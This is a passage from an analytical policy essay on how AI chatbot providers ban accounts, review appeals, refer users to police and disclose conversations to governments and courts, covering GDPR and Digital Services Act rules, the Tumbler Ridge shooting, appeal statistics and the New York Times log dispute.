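The benefit is easier to quantify for security work. In the earlier example, with 100 security testers for every attacker, observing more suspicious exchanges could not help distinguish the two groups. An identity check can, because it provides a different kind of evidence. If it approves 90 of every 100 testers and one of every 20 attackers, approved testers outnumber approved attackers by 1,800 to one, which would justify a much looser filter for approved users.

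The people without approval are worse off, because only about ten testers remain for each attacker among them. The probability that a heavily flagged user in that group is an attacker rises from about 1% to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A tester may lack the right documents, live in a country the programme does not cover, or have good reason to fear her government. She looks more suspicious because other people have identified themselves, even though her own behaviour has not changed.

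An identity check also can't show what someone intends. The undergraduates whom Anthropic caught hacking 50 organisations might well have passed one, since they had real names and one had an internship at a security company.

Many subscribers have already given the provider a name and a payment card, so an ID check mainly ends the anonymity of people on free accounts. Some of these people deliberately keep their name separate from a question about an abortion or an abusive partner. An ID check is therefore easy to defend when it is optional and unlocks something risky, such as hacking tools, but much harder to defend as a condition of asking ordinary questions.

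### From a flag to a closed account

OpenAI often warns users several times before banning them. In its first report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers 2024, the company described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns the user that the account may be closed. Repeated misuse can lead to a ban, and an egregious violation, such as uploading child abuse material, can lead to an immediate one. OpenAI said in the report that trained people had typically reviewed the individual violations and that a human agent reviewed appeals, but it promises less in its current policy.

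A user who wants to appeal follows the link in OpenAI's email or fills in a form. OpenAI asks for account details and any relevant context about how they used the service. Users will find it hard to provide that context if they don't know which conversation caused the ban. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process.

Anthropic lets banned users log in to reach the appeal form and, in most cases, download their data. *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* adds that the company may restrict the download depending on the violation, so a user may be unable to retrieve the conversation she needs for her appeal. If Anthropic pauses a whole organisation, a member whose account is in good standing can request a review. For customers who connect through their own software, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the entire account, so one person's misuse can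 count against everyone who uses it.

Users' reports of the process are unverified, but some are specific. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for cybersecurity firms writes that he pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs in offensive security. He says OpenAI closed his account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected his appeal in a message that he had seen other users quote word for word. He doubts that a person read the appeal. His story is plausible, since Anthropic's researchers found in 2024 that their own classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV.

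On 5 June 2026, a software fault wrongly suspended some OpenAI users' accounts. OpenAI acknowledged the error, and an outside record, Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), shows that OpenAI resolved it in under three hours. A user in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug of this kind, and a reply apparently from OpenAI's support staff confirmed that an issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. If reviewers did uphold bans that a bug had caused, they can't have checked whether those users had violated any rules.

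### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, and the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces its appeal figures. The two earliest rows come from Anthropic's reports on the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

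| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. That could mean Anthropic made more mistakes, got better at admitting them, or both.

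The figures don't show how many bans were wrong. Anthropic overturned about one ban in 270, which is a rough minimum for the share that were wrong if it restores accounts only when it has made a mistake. If people who did not appeal were innocent as often as appeals succeeded, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. But it could be too low, since reviewers may uphold wrongful bans and innocent people may give up.

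Timing also distorts the rate, because Anthropic warns that its replies to appeals are slower than normal, and some appeals from the first half of 2026 may have succeeded later. The scope of the reports also changed. In 2025, Anthropic described the banned accounts as violating its usage policy, but the later reports also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Some of the 11.4 million accounts may therefore have been banned only because their users logged in from an unsupported country.

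Anthropic could measure how often its bans are wrong by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample without knowing the original reasons. If 5% of bans were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would usually produce an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Staff would have to read the conversations behind those 1,000 bans, but this would intrude on far fewer people than the result could help.

OpenAI's figures are not comparable. It publishes its European data in separate spreadsheets, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service and counts each action separately when it takes several over the same content. The suspension total therefore overstates the number of accounts lost.

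Social media companies reverse their decisions more often than Anthropic does. Maynard, in *DSA appeals*, calculates from the companies' own reports that large platforms reversed their decisions in about four in ten of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. This doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate, because many of those complaints are about single posts, and a low reversal rate can also result from careless review of appeals.

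### Bans that software decides

Anthropic's 11.4 million bans average about 63,000 a day. If a person had spent five minutes on each, the work would have taken 950,000 hours, or roughly six months for a thousand full-time reviewers. Staff may have closed many linked accounts in a single decision, but software probably decided most of the rest.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions like these if their effects are significant enough. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A provider would probably rely on its contract with the user. It would then have to let the user have a person intervene, express a point of view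 and appeal (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

A provider can't avoid Article 22 merely by having someone approve what the software recommends. The CJEU's *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) depended on the factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A safety team that confirmed nearly every ban its classifier proposed would be in a similar position.

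Dutch courts have applied the rule to closed accounts. Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers lost a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber argued that its staff had checked the software's findings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the barristers at Fountain Court Chambers. The law firm BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information about the decision.

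WageIndicator reports that in a linked case, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked for information that included a "fraud probability score". The court treated the scoring as an automated decision too. An AI provider's record of how often its classifiers have flagged an account is a close equivalent, especially if it determines how strict the filters will be or whether the account is banned.

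The drivers had lost their work, whereas most banned chatbot users can switch to a competitor the same day. But a third Dutch case makes it easier to show a significant effect. In 2023, X's software made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find after he had posted about an EU proposal on child abuse material. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that this was an automated decision under Article 22, and that it affected him significantly because he used the account professionally. A freelance programmer who loses access to Claude would have a good argument on the same grounds, unlike someone who used it for recipes.

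### Whether the Digital Services Act covers chatbots

The Digital Services Act gives users more specific rights than the GDPR, and these apply even when a decision has no significant effect on the user. Under Article 17, a company that closes an account must give the user a statement of reasons, as described in *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025). The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the company free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent body.

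These articles, however, cover different kinds of service. Article 17 applies to any company that hosts content for its users, which arguably includes a chatbot that saves conversations. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. OpenAI's directory of custom chatbots and its developer forum fit that definition much better than a private chat with Claude, which reaches nobody else. A user might therefore have stronger rights to appeal a decision about a forum post than one about her whole account.

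The two companies describe their duties differently. OpenAI includes ChatGPT itself in its 2025 report and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only some aspects of Claude.ai come under the Act.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, including assessing risks to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. It is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, though OpenAI may have to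 assess it as a related system (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

The new status gives a banned user no appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 do not apply to search engines. It could still help indirectly, since an auditor examining risks to free expression could ask how often OpenAI closes accounts by mistake, and regulators could press the company to publish the answer.

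### One ban under the Mathews test

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, so a person banned by OpenAI can't invoke it. But the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is still a good way to work out how much process a decision deserves. George Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before losing his disability benefits. The Court considered how much he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and the government's interest, including the cost. It decided that the hearing could take place after the benefits stopped. Eldridge could send in written evidence beforehand and would get back pay if he won.

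Suppose a provider bans a recruiter like the one on OpenAI's forum. She loses her subscription, her saved work and a tool she uses every day. This is much less harmful than losing her income, but a serious ban may also cover any account she opens later.

The risk of error is high, because a security tester's CV lists the same techniques as an attacker's notes. Human review would help a great deal here, since a person who read the conversation would recognise a CV within a minute, while a second run of the same classifier would probably repeat the mistake.

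The provider wants to save money and keep attackers out. The account is already closed during an appeal, so taking a few days to review it puts nobody else at risk. The danger is that the reviewer will believe an attacker's story and reopen the account.

To compare these, suppose that a review costs the provider $15, a wrongful ban costs the user $500, and a reviewer corrects four out of five mistakes. If one appellant in ten is innocent, close to the share that Anthropic reinstated, each review saves users an average of $40, well above its cost. If the provider reviewed every ban before it took effect, and only one in 270 was wrong, each review would save users about $1.50, far less than its cost.

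So the test supports human review on appeal, but not before every ban, which is roughly what the Supreme Court decided about Eldridge. This conclusion depends on the error rate, which nobody outside the company knows. If more than about 4% of bans were wrong, reviewing them all in advance would be worthwhile too. The calculation also leaves out the harm that could follow if a reviewer reinstated an attacker, so a provider could reasonably demand more evidence in a weapons case than in this one.

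Spending 15 minutes on each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would have taken about 100,000 hours, or roughly a hundred full-time reviewers, which a company of its size can afford.

### Who reads the conversation

A reviewer has to read a user's content to tell a CV from an attack plan, so the right to a human decision means the user loses some privacy. In the recruiter's case, so do the job candidates whose CVs are read, and they never agreed to the review.

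A provider's appeal form could show the user which exchange the system flagged and ask whether a person may read it. The provider should select the exchange, since an attacker would offer only harmless ones, and the user could add others that explain it. Her consent would not be entirely free, because she might lose the account if she refused, and a reviewer may already have read the exchange before the ban. But she would at least know what the reviewer will see, and could black out the candidates' names. Showing the exchange would tell an attacker what the system had caught, so the provider might have to withhold it in weapons cases. The choice is harder for customers who store their own records, because the provider has no text to review unless they hand it over.

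An independent reviewer would be better placed to contradict the company. Europe already has such reviewers for social media, including Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies under Article 21. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year in which it received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms, none of them a chatbot. In the nearly 3,000 cases where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

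Its experience with closed accounts is discouraging, though. More than 5,000 of these disputes were within its remit, but the platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. In most of the other cases it decided, it ruled for the user by default. Its rulings do not bind the platforms, so a user could win and still have no account. Decisions took 65 days on average.

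Independent review of chatbot bans would require providers to hand over the evidence, which would often be more than a single post. The centre asks a platform for the last item that led to the suspension, but a chatbot ban may depend on forty conversations, and another stranger would then read all of them. This loss of privacy is a good reason to reserve outside review for people who still want it after losing an internal appeal.

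Suspending an account before banning it makes mistakes less harmful, though it does not reduce how much the provider reads. The provider could freeze the account, name the category of violation, and give the user a week to reply before deleting anything or looking for her other accounts. An attacker would learn that he had been detected, but he would learn the same from a ban. Some suspensions could be partial. OpenAI already does this with Daybreak, where people who lose their special access keep their ordinary account and chats. The recruiter could lose help with hacking techniques for a week and still use ChatGPT to write letters.

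The three options work best in sequence. A suspension gives the user time to decide what to disclose. A reviewer with the power to reverse the decision then reads only what the user discloses and the flagged exchange, and an outside body takes the few cases that remain in dispute. If a user appears to be planning an attack on a named person, the provider would have to read the user's conversations before asking what the user is willing to disclose.

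### A service without AI

The other human alternative in the White House's Blueprint, a service without the automated system, means little for ChatGPT itself, because the AI is the service. It matters when a business customer has replaced its staff with a chatbot. If a patient's question about an overdose triggers a hospital chatbot's filter, the patient needs a phone number that a nurse answers, and the hospital has to provide it.

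Providers have a similar duty in their own customer service. The Digital Services Act requires online services to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. In Mekić's case, the Amsterdam court also found that X had not met this requirement. OpenAI's designated contact point for European users is an AI chat. The company also lists an American telephone number, but does not say whether a person answers it.

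## When conversations reach the police or a court

A ban involves only the provider and the user, but some conversations are disclosed outside the company. The provider can voluntarily give a conversation to the police, a government can demand it, or a party to a lawsuit can obtain it through a court. Whoever receives it may be able to arrest the user or use her words against her.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

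On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. According to the German broadcaster DW, she then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

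OpenAI had closed the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a police referral. They found a violation of OpenAI's rules but no "credible and imminent planning". The account was flagged for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

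According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Israel National News, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Some employees urged the company to notify Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned people who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public.

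It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. They could have read the chats alongside that history, which OpenAI did not have, and scenarios that looked ambiguous to a reviewer might have alarmed an officer who knew about the guns. But the police had already known enough to remove the guns once, and another visit eight months before the attack might have changed nothing. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI along with the shooter's access to weapons and mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

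OpenAI was also slow to come forward. The Canadian site Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI did not mention the account at a planned meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting. The company asked them for a police contact a day later.

### How Canada responded

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that ministers threatened to force changes through planned bills on privacy and online harms if the company did not make them itself.

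In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to spell out a plan to be referred. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, local helplines for users in distress and better detection of people who return after a ban.

She said only that the criteria had changed "several months ago", and Global News could not get a more exact date from the company. The date matters because if OpenAI relaxed its threshold before the shooting, it could have applied the new threshold to accounts it had recently banned, including this one.

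Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. He later said that the company had agreed, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to the technology site BetaKit. A provider can carry out such a review only if it has kept a year of flagged conversations, so the request is also an argument for longer retention.

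Canada's privacy regulators were meanwhile pressing OpenAI to collect less personal information. In May, the federal commissioner and three provincial ones published the results of a joint investigation into how the company had trained ChatGPT. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) reported that OpenAI had gathered too much personal information, some of it sensitive, and had fallen short on consent and on people's ability to delete their data. The investigation did not concern the police referral. Privacy law was not the obstacle to that referral, because the federal act lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security.

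That act permits disclosure but does not require it. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argued that restricting access to chatbots would not close this gap because it would not specify what companies should do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. By late September, British Columbia's attorney general was asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

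### When providers tell the police

OpenAI refers a user to the police if it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. After the first human review, it investigates cases that look serious in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

OpenAI treats suicide differently and, according to CADE, does not automatically refer users who may harm themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy. But Altman wrote in 2025 that the company would contact the authorities about a minor who was considering suicide if harm was imminent and it could not reach the parents.

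American law limits how far OpenAI can lower its threshold for reporting conversations to the police. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store electronic communications for the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents to the government. One exception allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. If the Act covers chatbots, as seems likely, a provider may report an imminent attack but would struggle to justify sending the police every disturbing story.

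European law goes further. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If chatbots count as hosting services, the duty to report a case like Tumbler Ridge in Europe might have depended on whether the reviewers suspected such a crime, which is a lower bar than an imminent and credible risk.

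Anthropic has published no comparable threshold, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026). Its nearest public statement is that it may respond to police requests without a court order if disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It also makes referrals of its own. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, deputies in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly threatened in a chat with Claude to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

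In other cases, Anthropic was itself the target. Brinsa describes a user who allegedly threatened its chief executive. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* covers a man in South Korea who threatened Anthropic's headquarters. The company gave his messages and data to the FBI, and the police who visited him found nothing dangerous. Anthropic had good reason to take these threats seriously, but a company is hardly neutral when it judges threats to its own staff. If Anthropic published its threshold for reporting users to the police, outsiders could check whether it treats threats to other people the same way.

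OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

A referral can have serious consequences for the user, even in a case that OpenAI cites as a success. A farmer in Brazil allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had raised a subject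 himself or was responding to the chatbot. A provider that reports a user should therefore send both sides of the conversation.

### The therapist's duty to warn

People who want providers to report more can point to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university therapist that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

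The comparison is persuasive when a user names a victim and describes a plan. OpenAI may be the only other party that knows, and saving the victim's life matters far more than the user's interest in secrecy.

The comparison with therapists is less persuasive for ambiguous cases, which are the ones a change in the reporting threshold would affect. A therapist has met the patient and can ask what he meant, arrange treatment or see him again. OpenAI's reviewer has only the text of a stranger who may be writing fiction, and has few options besides banning the user or calling the police. Tarasoff was killed even though her killer's therapist had told the police about him.

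A duty to warn may also backfire, because patients who fear exposure might avoid treatment and therapists might avoid dangerous patients. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. States differ in many other ways, so this one estimate is not decisive, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings would reduce deaths.

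Suppose a looser threshold increased OpenAI's referrals from 200 to 2,000 a quarter, and two of the 1,800 additional people would otherwise have attacked someone. Police would then make about 900 unnecessary visits for each additional dangerous person they reached. These numbers are invented, but a ratio like this is plausible because rare events are hard to detect accurately. Most of the visits would only frighten people, but some could be fatal, especially in the United States, where about a fifth of the people in The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings had shown signs of mental illness.

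The effect on people who are never reported could be larger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in a thousand of them stopped confiding in ChatGPT after reading about arrests, that would be more than 1,000 people. OpenAI's policy is not to report suicidal adults automatically, but that would not reassure users who don't know about it. How much people would lose by no longer confiding in ChatGPT is disputed. For some, the chatbot is the first to suggest a helpline, but several families blame it for a relative's suicide and have sued.

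So the case for a low threshold is weak unless referrals usually lead to a skilled response. OpenAI could learn how its referrals turn out by asking police what they found. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argues that companies should disclose more about their practices rather than report more users. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country. It would be even more useful to publish the share of visits in which police found no threat.

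OpenAI also has milder responses. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. Ending the conversation does not protect a victim from a determined attacker, but it avoids the risk of sending armed police to the home of someone who is only writing fiction.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US federal law requires a company that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and to preserve the reported material for a year. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly fail to report such material.

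OpenAI says its reports may include the material and information about the user and the child. The center reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI filed about 700 reports a day in the first half of 2026. The company may file several reports about one user or one image, and it also counts supplements to earlier reports, so this figure is not a count of offenders.

A strict duty makes more sense for child abuse images than for threats, because possessing such an image is itself a crime and the image is evidence that a child has been harmed. A violent sentence in a chat is usually not a crime or evidence that anyone has been harmed.

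Mistakes still happen and can be terrible for the person accused. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. A parent who uploads the same kind of photograph to a chatbot and asks about a rash runs a similar risk. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for higher-quality reports, which would help investigators find victims faster. If a report noted that the user had asked a medical question, it would also help them rule out such a parent.

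### What governments demand

Governments rarely ask for chatbot records, but they ask much more often than they used to. The table shows the requests OpenAI and Anthropic received in each period. Account details include names, email addresses and payment records, while content means prompts, responses and files.

| Provider and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
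|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The number of requests OpenAI received for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months. Even so, it made more referrals of its own in the third quarter of 2026 than it received requests in the previous six months.

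The companies do not grant every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, and for seven of the 20 other requests. The table excludes American national security demands because companies may report them only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 249.

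OpenAI's policy on government requests requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, and at least a subpoena for account details (OpenAI, 2026). The request must identify the account and specify a time period. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. This promise does not cover OpenAI's own referrals, so a user may get more notice when a judge has approved the disclosure than when nobody outside the company has reviewed it.

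American police can also ask a company to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and then for another 90. They don't need a judge's approval to do this. A conversation due for deletion after 30 days can therefore remain stored for months.

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT records became public in October 2025. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes how an undercover Homeland Security agent was chatting with the administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The agent did not know the administrator's identity, so investigators asked OpenAI to identify whoever had received those exact answers. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet of data.

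Gizmodo reported that the prompts appeared to have nothing to do with the crimes. One of them, according to Forbes, which found the warrant, was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. There was no reason for a safety classifier to flag that prompt, but it was useful because OpenAI had kept it and could search for it.

Pfefferkorn, a surveillance law specialist at Stanford, accepts that this warrant was narrow and well supported, since it covered one person whom the government had good reason to suspect. She worries about "reverse prompt warrants", which would require a company to identify everyone who had typed a certain question. Google has received many similar demands to identify people by their search terms. In 2023, the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters before someone planted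 pipe bombs there. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad" and fought it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

With a similar warrant, police could ask a chatbot provider to identify everyone who had discussed abortion pills in a state that bans them. OpenAI requires a request to identify the account, which would seem to exclude such a warrant, but a company can change its policy, and a court can order it to comply anyway. Google eventually protected users' location histories by changing how it stored them, so that it could no longer answer such warrants. Chatbot providers cannot easily do the same if they need readable logs to find attackers.

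### When American law calls it a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. On a strict reading, it would also apply to anything a user types into ChatGPT.

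The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a man's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court held that they needed one, because the records gave a detailed picture of his life and his phone created them without any real choice on his part.

Only half of this reasoning applies to chat logs. They can reveal more about a person than her movements do, but she chooses to type every word. A better precedent for the user may be *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that the contents of emails remain protected even though a company stores them. The government could answer that an email company carries a message to someone else, whereas OpenAI's system is the prompt's intended recipient.

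Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Stored Communications Act already requires a warrant for prompts and responses. Courts have treated a visit to a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though only a computer replies. Federal agents also seem to accept that they need a warrant. They used one for OpenAI and another to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. She admits that the agent in the OpenAI case may have just copied his usual form. Users therefore have reasonable protection in practice, but it depends partly on company policies, and xAI's policy lists a subpoena among the documents the company may accept.

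The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that scans its own service. It can apply if the government orders the scan, or encourages it so strongly that the company acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways, even tests that federal rules authorised but did not require, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and made plain that it wanted the results.

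This is why the law requires providers to report child abuse material they find but does not require them to look for it. If Congress ordered providers to scan every chat for evidence of crime, a court might treat each scan as a government search without a warrant or any suspicion of the individual. Defendants could then ask the court to exclude the evidence, so a law meant to catch attackers might help some of them avoid conviction. Defendants could make the same argument if officials used threats to pressure providers into "voluntary" scanning.

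Whether the police need a warrant can also depend on whether an employee of the provider has read the content. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's images to known abuse material, and an investigator opened them although nobody at Google had. The Ninth Circuit held that he needed a warrant. Other appeals courts have disagreed, but where *Wilson* applies, the police can view the same material without a warrant if the provider's staff have already viewed it. Under that rule, monitoring that keeps staff from reading a chat would also give the user some protection from the police.

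### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

A litigant who wants one person's chats will normally have to ask that person for them. Courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act to bar companies from giving users' content to private parties in response to a subpoena. In its instructions for civil cases, OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users where it can, and may object if someone seeks an opponent's data without first trying to get it from the opponent.

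The lawsuit by The New York Times was different because OpenAI was the defendant. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had used its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Users' conversations were evidence of what ChatGPT produced. The Times argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

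On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted expecting OpenAI to erase them within 30 days. It did not affect enterprise customers or those with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

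OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October, but the company still had to keep some of the chats it had already saved. The people who had deleted those chats were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had done nothing related to it.

The parties were also arguing over older logs. The Times wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. Judge Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. The suit was still pending in November 2026.

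The order safeguarded the logs by letting only the other side's lawyers and experts use them, under confidentiality rules. The judges also had a good reason to reject the search OpenAI wanted, because conversations that did not reproduce news articles could be relevant to its defence that ChatGPT usually does not reproduce them.

A small sample of conversations can affect a large share of users. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected for a random sample of 20 million. Someone with 1,000 conversations would have about a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample. Removing users' names would not always hide their identities, because a chat about a divorce may mention the person's town, job and children's ages.

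A newspaper sought these logs to prove its case against OpenAI, which had kept them for other purposes. Even if a provider keeps its promise to use a safety log only for safety, that promise does not bind a judge or the police. The risk of disclosure grows with each month of retention and with the amount of readable text. A regulator weighing the benefits of keeping logs longer should therefore count the users who could be exposed in an unrelated investigation or lawsuit, including those no classifier flagged.

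### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

In September 2025, Altman proposed changing the law to give conversations with AI the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. This protection, called privilege, generally prevents a court from forcing either side to reveal what they said. He accepted exceptions for automated monitoring of serious misuse and for human review of the most serious risks, including threats to life and massive cyberattacks.

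The proposal responds to a real problem. Someone who describes her symptoms to a doctor has protections that she lacks when she gives ChatGPT the same description, and people who cannot afford a lawyer have more reason to ask a chatbot about their legal troubles. The proposal also serves OpenAI's interests, since a broad privilege could have helped the company avoid giving the 20 million logs to The New York Times.

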